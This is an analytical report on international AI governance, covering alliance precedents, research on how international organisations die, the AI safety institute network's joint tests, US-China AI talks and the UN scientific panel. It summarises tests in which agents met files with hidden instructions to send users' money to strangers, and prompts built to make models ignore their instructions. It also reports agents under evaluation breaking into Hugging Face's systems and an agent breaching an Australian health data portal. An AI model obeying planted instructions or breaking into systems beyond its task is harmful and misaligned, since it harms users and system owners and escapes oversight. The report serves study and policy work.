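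However, a missile launch is a single decision that governments can in principle discuss, whereas soldiers might send an AI system thousands of requests a day, too many for members to vote on each one. Members could agree on permitted uses in advance, but whoever ran the servers would have to enforce the rules. Giving each member its own copy of the model would give it real control, but its partners could no longer stop it from misusing the copy or letting an enemy steal it.

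A consultation group would be easier to set up. Allies could discuss which military decisions to leave to AI and how to test the systems first, perhaps in more detail than diplomats do in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They would have strong reason to do so if their forces had to fight alongside American forces using these systems. As in the Nuclear Planning Group, the leading state would have to reveal some of its plans but would still make the final decision.

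Cha's argument might apply to AI too. A partner with access to an American model could pass it to China or use it in a cyberattack that other countries blamed on the United States. If Washington feared this, it might prefer a separate agreement with each partner, so that it could cut off one without consulting the rest.

The nuclear-free zone is a less reliable guide. A group of states could agree not to use certain military AI systems, and it would not need a great power's signature. But the agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear-free zone, because international inspectors can track nuclear material, while software is easy to copy and hide. It would also protect its members less, since a foreign military could use AI against them over the internet without sending a ship or missile into the region.

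Other parts of this history depended on the threat of war. West Germany accepted a minor role in NATO's nuclear planning because it relied on American protection against the Soviet Union. A country that only wants a better AI model has less reason to accept such terms. The EDC also depended on fear of an attack. Pleven proposed it four months after the Korean War began, but the French Assembly did not vote until more than a year after the war ended. An AI consortium proposed after a serious accident or attack could similarly lose support if its treaty takes four years to reach a vote.

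## How often do international organisations die, and what predicts it?

The Asian Monetary Fund, Ariane and SEATO are well known, so they may not be typical. Political scientists have also compiled lists of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and worked out which ones died. Roughly two in five have, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as dead.

### Two deaths in five

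*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) had died by 2015. It included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and it excluded those created by other organisations. It counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged into another body, a substantially different successor replaced it, or it did nothing for more than ten years.

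Most of the organisations that died were fairly young, with an average age of 23. Forty-seven died within ten years of their founding, which is 22% of the deaths but only about 8% of all 561 organisations. The 8% is the more useful estimate of a new organisation's risk, but it is probably a little low because the count stopped in 2015. An organisation that became inactive in 2008 had not been inactive for ten years by then, so it was not counted as dead.

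Deaths cluster around political upheavals. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations died. The share was 5% in the 1980s, then rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then estimated how an organisation's features change its "hazard", the risk that it dies at a given time if it has survived until then. In this kind of model, a coefficient of *b* multiplies the hazard by *e^b*. The coefficient for each additional member state is −0.032, so ten more members multiply the hazard by *e*^(−0.32), which reduces it by about 27%. She warns that successful organisations also attract members, so a large membership may partly be a result of success. Technical and scientific organisations have a hazard about 40% lower than economic ones.

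She also reports that European organisations were seven times as likely to die as global ones, which probably exaggerates the difference. The model compares organisations with the same membership rules, but 94 of the 110 global ones were in principle open to every state, so there were few global organisations to compare with European ones. The raw death rates were much closer, at 41% for regional organisations and 28% for global ones. When she counts organisations with successors as survivors, the ratio of European to global deaths in the model falls to about 2.3 and is no longer statistically significant.

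The First World War is a small test of the same ideas. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had died by 1929. The war ended nine of the 12 European organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones. Survivors had an average of 14 members, compared with seven for those that died. The survivors included the organisations that set common rules for telegraphs and post, which were useful to everyone without threatening anyone.

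Technical work was not always free of politics, however. One European body had been making railway equipment compatible across borders since 1882. Because armies moved by rail, France and Germany competed for control of the body. It formally survived the First World War but was practically deadlocked after 1914, and it dissolved in 1938. A network that compares ways of testing AI could have the same trouble if governments came to see the tests as a military matter.

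### When is an organisation really dead?

Of the 218 deaths, 61 organisations had a successor, 40 merged into another body, 58 dissolved without either, and 48 simply faded away. (The rest expired or left no clear record.) Different definitions therefore give very different death rates:

| What counts as a death | Deaths | Share of 561 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| All 218 deaths | 218 | 39% |
| All except organisations that faded away | 170 | 30% |
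| All except those with successors or mergers | 117 | 21% |

The second row shows one way formal records overstate survival. Nobody voted to close those 48 organisations, so a researcher who looked only for formal closures would have listed them as alive.

The third row shows that cooperation can continue after an organisation dies. The organisation behind the failed Europa rocket merged with a space research body in 1975 to form the European Space Agency. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that 21 of them partly survived, through legal ties or assets that passed to other bodies. The Western European Union, for example, partly survived in the EU.

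Formal records also miss organisations that still meet but achieve almost nothing, which Gray (2018) calls "zombies" in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*. She studied international economic organisations with a secretariat and staff from 1950 onwards, and counted one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated goals. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Counting only deaths would put the survival rate at 90%, because it would include the zombies.

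Her sample is narrower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's, so the 38% zombie rate may not hold for all organisations. Economic organisations often promise to remove trade barriers, which governments readily agree to but struggle to carry out.

Zombie organisations can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation that dates from 1988, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. An attempt to restart it in 2001 failed because Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. It did not meet in full again until 2012, eighteen years after it had stopped. A rule that counts an organisation as dead after ten years without meeting would have counted this one as dead before it revived.

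Judging an organisation's progress is harder than counting its meetings. The Economic Community of West African States was founded in 1975 to free trade and achieved little of that, but it later built what many people regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which avoids some of these judgements. The method works less well for an organisation that never did much. The Chiang Mai lending pool, for example, has never made a loan, so it might look steady.

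Gray thinks the main difference between living organisations and zombies is their staff. Organisations compete for capable officials, who prefer secretariats that are in attractive cities and let them make some decisions without asking every member.

### Staff and the balance of power

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, also found that staff mattered, though they measured the number of staff and not their quality. They sampled 150 organisations from a list of 534 covering 1815 to 2014. The sample was random within each region and policy field, except that they made sure it included six prominent organisations, such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and nine had merged into an existing one. Debre and Dijkstra used "death" only for the other 36, which had ended without being replaced or merged.

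Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a 77% lower risk of death than smaller ones over the whole period, and an 89% lower risk after 1945. Their officials may help members reach compromises, find new work for the organisation when the old work runs out, or look for other donors. For instance, when the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more and was able to continue.

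The size of this effect is open to doubt. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Where reference books gave no sign of a large staff, Debre and Dijkstra recorded a small one. Forgotten organisations are likely to have poor records, so the researchers may have recorded some large dead organisations as small. Governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and Debre and Dijkstra accept that their results cannot separate the effect of the staff's work from the effect of the commitment of the states that pay them.

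Only four of the large organisations in the sample died. Three of these deaths followed German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a body for cooperation on computing, which died because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO had begun to compete with it. It is the closest of the four to an AI consortium, and it died without a war or a change in the world order.

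*The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) similarly found that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with 21 major deaths since 1815.

Debre and Dijkstra also tested several political explanations. Wars between members and the distribution of power among them had no statistically significant effect on death. Disagreement between members, measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly, made organisations more likely to be replaced but not more likely to die. Treaty clauses that make an organisation easier to amend or leave did not help it survive. Organisations that could decide by majority vote were more likely to die in their early years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to die after about a decade.

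These results do not rule out that great powers endanger international organisations. The study measured how power was distributed among an organisation's own members, so it would miss the effect of a hostile state outside. It also covered only 36 deaths and tested about a dozen variables, so it could miss a moderate effect.

### When a leading state leaves

Researchers have studied withdrawals separately from deaths. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits since 1914. They found that states often leave to force changes, that leaving harms them, and that many exits are temporary.

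Earlier work by the same two researchers examined about 200 withdrawals in a study of 493 organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their interests diverged from those of the other members, and when other states had left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause of withdrawals.

A single departure usually does little damage. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a working paper, used data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one member's exit could have no effect on an organisation's lifespan, but that several exits raised the risk of death. It also found that when a region's dominant power left, the shock could lead to reform and even bring countries back. UNESCO's survival after the American departure in 1984 fits the finding on single exits. The result for regional powers may not apply to a country that supplies a large share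 of a worldwide organisation's money, or most of the chips in a computing pool.

The United States is now providing a much larger test. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). On 7 January 2026 he issued a memorandum on leaving organisations, conventions and treaties that he considered contrary to American interests (United Nations University, 2026). By March, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas described announced withdrawals from "dozens of international bodies".

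The death statistics will be slow to show any effect. If a body stopped all activity in 2026 for lack of American money, but nobody formally closed it, it would not count as dead until 2036 under the ten-year rule. A state that announces its withdrawal may also have to give notice before it can leave, and most states keep paying their dues until they have officially left. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data would not include treaties without a secretariat or bodies that belong to a larger organisation. Earlier evidence will come from budgets, staff numbers and meetings, and from whether other governments replace the American money or follow the United States out.

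### The proposals that never became organisations

All these studies begin after an organisation has come into existence. They can show which organisations die, but they cannot show how often a great power prevents one from being born. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's rules would exclude most of the cases discussed so far:

| Arrangement | What happened | Could it be in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Monetary Fund | Japan dropped the proposal in 1997 | No, it never existed |
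| European Defence Community | Six states signed, but France did not ratify | No, it never began work |
| Nuclear Planning Group | NATO created it in 1966 | No, it belongs to another organisation |
| SEATO | It closed in 1977 | Yes, as a death |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | It opened despite American opposition | No, the list stops at organisations from 2005 |

The missing proposals can make opposition look helpful. Suppose governments propose 100 organisations and a great power opposes 20 of them, stopping 15 before they start. The other five have unusually determined backers, and only one (20%) later dies. All 80 unopposed organisations begin work, and 32 (40%) die.

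Only four of the 20 proposals that faced opposition (20%) led to an organisation that lasted, compared with 48 of the 80 others (60%). A researcher who looked only at organisations that were founded would find a death rate of 20% among those that had faced opposition and 40% among the rest, so opposition would seem to halve the risk.

Existing AI consortia are a biased sample for the same reason, since any that a great power stopped before founding are missing.

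A researcher could partly correct for this by searching old communiqués, ministers' speeches and diplomatic archives for proposals that never produced an organisation. Such a search would find the East Asian Economic Caucus and the 1949 plan for a Pacific pact. Ideas that officials dropped in private because they expected Washington or Beijing to object would be much harder to find, and nobody knows how many there have been.

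## Which AI safety research and testing arrangements do great powers accept?

One plausible claim is that great powers will share AI testing methods and information, but will refuse binding limits on their own AI and won't let foreign governments examine their models. Events since 2018 mostly fit this claim. The evidence is mainly about the United States, because China has not been a member of most of these arrangements.

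### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which establishes what climate scientists agree on and sets out how governments might respond. In June 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans for an International Panel on AI. It would be a global point of reference for research results and good practice, according to a statement by the Prime Minister of Canada. The two countries hoped to set it up through the G7, and they published its mandate that December. Just over a year later, it had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI and every G7 member except the United States supported it, as WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported.

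The Trump administration argued that the plan put too much emphasis on regulation, which would hold back American innovation, according to an Associated Press report in LatestLY. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that White House officials feared for American technology companies, although the group's recommendations would not be binding. France's digital minister, Cédric O, warned Washington that staying out would help China.

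The United States joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in May 2020. *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press report in Manufacturing Business Technology, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, as saying a year of negotiations had made it clear that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition. The 15 founding members, which included India and the EU but not China, issued a statement on 15 June, published by the UK government as *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

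According to Kratsios, American resistance changed the partnership before it began. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he had to explain the administration's reversal. The founders had also dropped the word "panel" by the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, nine months before Washington joined, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. They had mainly planned to share research, so they may not have given up much. The main loss was probably the chance that the body would one day advise governments on how to regulate AI, as the climate panel does on emissions.

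In July 2024 the members merged the partnership into the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. According to the OECD, all members now take part on an equal footing, and a new country can join only by consensus. Any member can therefore keep China out. The OECD later listed 46 member countries, two more than before, with the addition of Malta and Saudi Arabia.

### Ten institutes and three joint tests

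In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Other governments followed, and a year later the United States invited nine other governments to San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States took the chair, and the other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a founding member, according to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that includes the US institute.

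Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research into fake images and other synthetic content. The United States promised $3.8 million of this through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

The network's most substantial work has been three joint tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports and recorded what each institute did:

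| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second test, February 2025 | Third test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How to run a test together | Safety in ten languages | Safety of AI agents in nine languages |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan, with Britain on cybersecurity | Singapore, with Britain on cybersecurity |
| American role | Co-led, and ran the test in 14 languages | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis | None recorded |

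In the pilot, the three leaders tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. According to a NIST report, they knew some of the questions were too easy to reveal much about a strong model, but they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test jointly. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

The second test checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated about 700 prompts into nine languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or private information, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers at the institutes marked the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were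 usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions.

The institutes also had another AI model mark the answers to find out whether it could replace the human markers. Its marks differed from theirs more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% in Japanese.

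The third test covered agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Two models each received 156 tasks per language. In one kind of task, the agent had to read an otherwise harmless file that contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. It passed only if it ignored the instruction completely. The larger model passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

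These rates overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or mishandling its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. The institutes also ran each test only once, and a difference of two percentage points between languages is only about three tasks.

AI markers did worse here than in the second test. They disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the marking model. When they disagreed, it was usually because the AI markers were too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. This was probably the exercise's most useful finding, because evaluators who cannot afford many human markers are tempted to rely on AI ones.

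Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. A lack of money cannot fully explain this, since Canada is rich, and either institute may have chosen its role. The automated marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the marking tools.

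The United States went from co-leader to commentator to having no role within eight months. President Trump returned to office in January 2025, between the first two tests, and his administration was much less interested in AI safety. The others could still continue without the United States. Anyone could download nearly all the models they tested, so they needed no developer's permission and only modest computing power.

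### Did the new name change the work?

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June, when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

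CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Two months later, NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China seems very unlikely to be invited to join on those terms.

The work did change. In 2024 the members said they wanted a common understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them, and they agreed on principles for assessing those risks. After San Diego they published eight points of agreement on how to conduct and report evaluations, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For instance, evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and consider different languages. The members left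 open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which is for independent organisations that test AI. It explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to show its full ability, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on several earlier publications, especially one by the US standards agency NIST. The United States has therefore had considerable influence on the network's shared methods since it stopped taking part in the joint tests.

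It is less clear that American pressure caused the change. The network published its third test in July 2025, five months before it changed its name, and Adan and colleagues had found no later test by October 2026. The testing may have stopped because of its cost, or because the institutes wanted to fix their methods first. Participants in the third test had already said they cared more about methods than about the models' scores.

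The speed of the change fits Lipscy's theory, because the network would be easy to replace. It adapted within a year of the change of government in Washington, whereas UNESCO took about 15 years to reform after the United States left in 1984. No public evidence shows that Washington threatened to leave the network, but the other members almost certainly knew that it disliked the word "safety". The United States was still a member in July 2026, six months after President Trump ordered it to leave dozens of other international bodies.

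The testing network still meets and publishes, but by October 2026 it had gone 15 months without publishing a joint test.

### Who gets to test an unreleased model?

Tests of downloadable models reveal little about a developer's unreleased models. A government needs the developer's cooperation to examine those.

Britain has had early access to American AI models. In October 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes each tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). They tested its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings in advance. They published only the American results on biology. Both institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December, according to NIST.

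The American government therefore did not object in principle to a foreign government examining an unreleased American model, and it even worked alongside the British. But the companies gave access voluntarily, for a limited time, and to the United States' closest intelligence partner. The other eight members of the network had no part in either test. This bilateral arrangement resembles the separate defence treaties the United States signed with its Asian allies.

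The joint tests also show why control over access may matter more than access itself. Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works through a company's online service sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and that the company can end the arrangement. An institute that hopes to test the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

### Shared research money and a shared report

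Some safety research doesn't need a great power's consent because a middle power can pay for it. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the American AI company Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which donated cloud computing. Grants could be as large as £1 million, which is a lot for a university team but a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

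The American government had little reason to oppose the project, which imposed no rules and could help American companies make their products more reliable. The donated computing is still a weak point, because companies usually give researchers a fixed amount of credit. Amazon's ordinary research credits run for 12 months at a time, according to Adan and colleagues. A fund that depends on such gifts may struggle to support a five-year study.

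Canada and Germany have promised much less. Their ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI in Munich on 14 February 2026. Most of it concerns computing power, business and training, but it also names safe-by-design AI as a possible subject for cooperation, particularly the work of LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions no funding for this cooperation and no deadline for starting it.

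Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. Its advisory panel had members from the EU, the OECD, the United Nations and 30 countries, including the United States and China.

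The second edition came out in February 2026. China, Britain and the EU were again among its backers, but the United States declined to support it, as Bengio confirmed at the time.

The United States stayed out of Bengio's report, even though the report recommends no policies and nobody has to act on it. This is the clearest exception to the idea that great powers readily share information. In the same month, CAISI was praising the network's consensus on testing methods. One possible explanation is that CAISI helped write the consensus and could steer it away from questions of risk, while Bengio's experts would reach their own conclusions, which other governments might use to justify regulation. The Global Partnership had faced a similar objection in 2019.

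The American refusal did not stop the report, which draws mostly on published research and needs neither American chips nor secret data. The report did lose some influence in Washington, which regulates most of the companies it covers.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Chinese officials treated the American worry about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the discussion to export controls, according to four attendees interviewed by the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But in Peru that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

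The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its skill at breaking into computer systems. When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a wider dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

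A hotline is useful only if both sides know when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the work. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger.

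Such incidents may also affect other countries. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but that network writes testing guides and has no announced role in reporting incidents. The new channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so a middle power would depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

Before the US and Chinese leaders met again, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He did not suggest that either would test the other's models. The source, HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), is a repost and so not the strongest.

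After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

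The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump did not explain what the guardrails would cover, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Neither government announced that the incident channel had begun to operate.

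Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin*, the three issued a declaration on nuclear risks, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. The article's account of the declaration does not mention AI.

The promises on nuclear command and military decisions limit what the two governments may do with AI, so great powers do accept some limits. But they give up little by accepting these. Generals in both countries presumably want to keep control of their own weapons, and neither promise is known to include inspections or a penalty for breaking it. The word "involved" could also mean anything from a commander who studies the evidence for an hour to an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

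The two governments have been much less willing to limit their ability to compete. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump had delayed tougher restrictions to avoid insulting China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), so chip policy and diplomacy do affect each other. If Chinese officials shift the guardrail talks to export controls, as they did in Switzerland in 2024, the two sides may again make little progress on safety.

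## What difference does the voting rule make at the United Nations?

The United Nations has handled AI under two voting rules. The General Assembly can decide by majority, and in February 2026 it appointed a scientific panel on AI although the United States objected. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, and in November 2026 a few military powers kept about 100 countries from starting negotiations on binding rules. A majority can create a body that a great power opposes, but it can't make that power share data, pay for the work or obey the result.

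### A panel and a dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country. Their annual report summarizes existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss the panel's report. The dialogue's two co-chairs then write a summary, so governments don't have to agree on a text.

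Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. A June 2025 draft from the UN General Assembly said only that an earlier UN agreement on digital technology concerned the non-military domain. The draft of 17 July extended this limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the final text kept it. Such drafts don't normally name the government behind a change, so this one can't safely be attributed to the United States or Russia.

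UN General Assembly records show that the Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. The United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States may have preferred influencing the AI resolution's wording to losing another vote, but this is a guess.

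The United States asked for a vote six months later, when the Assembly had to approve the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

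Some Assembly decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast instead of a simple majority, but a two-thirds requirement would not have changed the result here. The United States was then withdrawing from dozens of other international bodies, but it could not withdraw from the panel because the panel has no member states. Two people each from the United States, China and Germany sit on it.

### Washington's objection and Beijing's case

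The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also quotes the United States as saying it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

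The panel has no authority over anyone, so this objection makes more sense as a worry about how other governments might use the panel's findings. That worry may also explain why Washington declined to back the International AI Safety Report that month.

China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In August 2025, the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, argued that developing countries should be fully included in shaping AI governance and that their sovereignty should be respected. Poorer countries have reason to prefer the UN, where each has a vote, to a group of rich democracies that may not invite them.

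China benefits from this too. Developing countries make up most of the Assembly, and the panel places few constraints on Beijing because it cannot inspect Chinese models or limit what Chinese companies build. China also has an alternative in WAICO, the organisation it launched in Shanghai.

### What the panel has produced

The panel first met in March 2026. By July it had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to its first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report concluded that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence of harm may act too late.

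The panel published this report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, answered that they did not make recommendations. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and Ressa said leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to a United Nations transcript.

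The journalist had a recent example in mind. In June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and it had lifted the order only the night before, after 18 days. A single government had been able to do this, while the UN's scientists could not even recommend that somebody test the models.

In September the panel published its first brief, on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. He said all three had now occurred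 together outside a laboratory. The panel also concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts as operating under the definition of survival used here, because it has published a report and a brief. Its next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. After that, the Assembly may vote on whether to continue the panel when it reviews its digital agreement in the session that begins in September 2027, and the United States could again be outvoted.

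### Whose data and whose money?

The resolution lets the panel analyse existing research but gives it no right to demand data from companies or governments. The panel therefore depends on what American and Chinese developers, and the few outsiders they let in, choose to publish. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's claims about AI's abilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though the panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

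The panel is in a weaker position than Britain's AI Security Institute, which has examined some American models before release. It can still do useful work by reviewing published studies, as climate scientists do. But it would know less if the leading companies published less about their models, and the Assembly could not compel them to publish more.

The resolution provided no new money either. It told the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to find staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. In February a reporter pointed out that the UN itself expected to run out of money in July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt someone would fund work of such global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He said only that "obligations are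 obligations" when the reporter asked why he was confident that the United States would pay its dues.

So far he has been right about the panel. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO supplied staff. Germany, Japan, Spain and an American philanthropy, the Omidyar Network Fund, contributed money or services. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel has not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. They found no sign that donors had influenced the report, but they want governments to pay into a common pool so that no donor can be linked to a particular piece of work.

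A panel of unpaid or lightly paid experts is cheap enough for a few middle powers to support. But its secretariat comes from the UN system, so the panel could still suffer if the United States doesn't pay its UN dues. The General Assembly sets each member's dues and can take away the vote of a member that falls two full years behind, but it has no quicker way to collect.

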